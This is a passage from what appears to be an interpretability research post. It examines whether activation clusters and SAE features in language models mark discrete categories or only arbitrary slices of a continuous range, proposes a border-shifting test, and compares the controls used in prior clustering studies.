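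*Towards Spectroscopy* controls for a different problem, that a feature matching one cluster may also be active on many others. It clusters tokens by their susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data, and looks for SAE features of Pythia-70M that are active on at least 80% of a cluster's tokens. It finds such a feature for 259 of 510 clusters. Most of these features were active less than 5% of the time on randomly chosen other clusters, so most of the matches aren't due to features that are active almost everywhere. But a cluster and an SAE feature could still match because both cover the same piece of a continuous range.

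### Moving the borders

A continuous range could produce much of this evidence. Suppose a model places the years of the twentieth century evenly along a line, and k-means with k = 10 cuts the line into decades. The clusters would explain 99% of the variance. A judge could easily tell 20 texts about the 1920s from 20 texts about the whole century, and moving an activation to the centre of the 1920s cluster would make the model write about that period. A probe could estimate the date of a text from the share of its tokens in each cluster. Clusters with different borders, such as 1915 to 1925, would work just as well.

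Shifting the borders can therefore help distinguish the two cases. If all borders move by half a piece, leaving half a piece at each end, the clusters still explain 99% of the variance on the evenly filled line. Now suppose the activations form ten tight groups, one in the middle of each original piece. The original clusters explain nearly 100% of the variance, but the shifted borders run through the middle of the groups, and the unexplained share rises to about 2.7%. Most of the variance lies between distant groups, so the change is easier to see in the unexplained share than in the explained share. A judge who sees random members of the shifted clusters should also notice that many of these clusters mix two groups.

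Studies of clusters in language models have mostly varied the number of clusters, which doesn't test whether the boundaries between them are in the right places.

| Study | Number of groups | Random data for comparison | Untrained network | Equal selection of clusters and SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | 1,000, plus merged siblings | No | No | No comparison with SAEs |
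| Heimersheim | About 4,000 and 16,000 | Yes, with unchecked code | No | Yes, all activations counted |
| Qwen2.5-7B experiment | 64 to 2,048 | No | No | No |
| Rumbelow | 203 to 20,295 | No | No | Same rule, but different numbers of candidates |
| Shafran and colleagues | 1,000 to 32,000 | No | No | Random samples for steering, different tests for readability |

The Qwen experiment is well suited to testing for categories beyond individual words. Several of its 2,048 clusters consist of the word "in", including one for "in" after a verb, one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence. The input token is almost the same in all three, so differences in vocabulary can't explain a gap between them. Researchers could test for a gap by measuring the density of new occurrences of "in" between two of these centroids. They could also steer from one centroid to the other in small steps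 to test whether the model uses the clusters as discrete categories.
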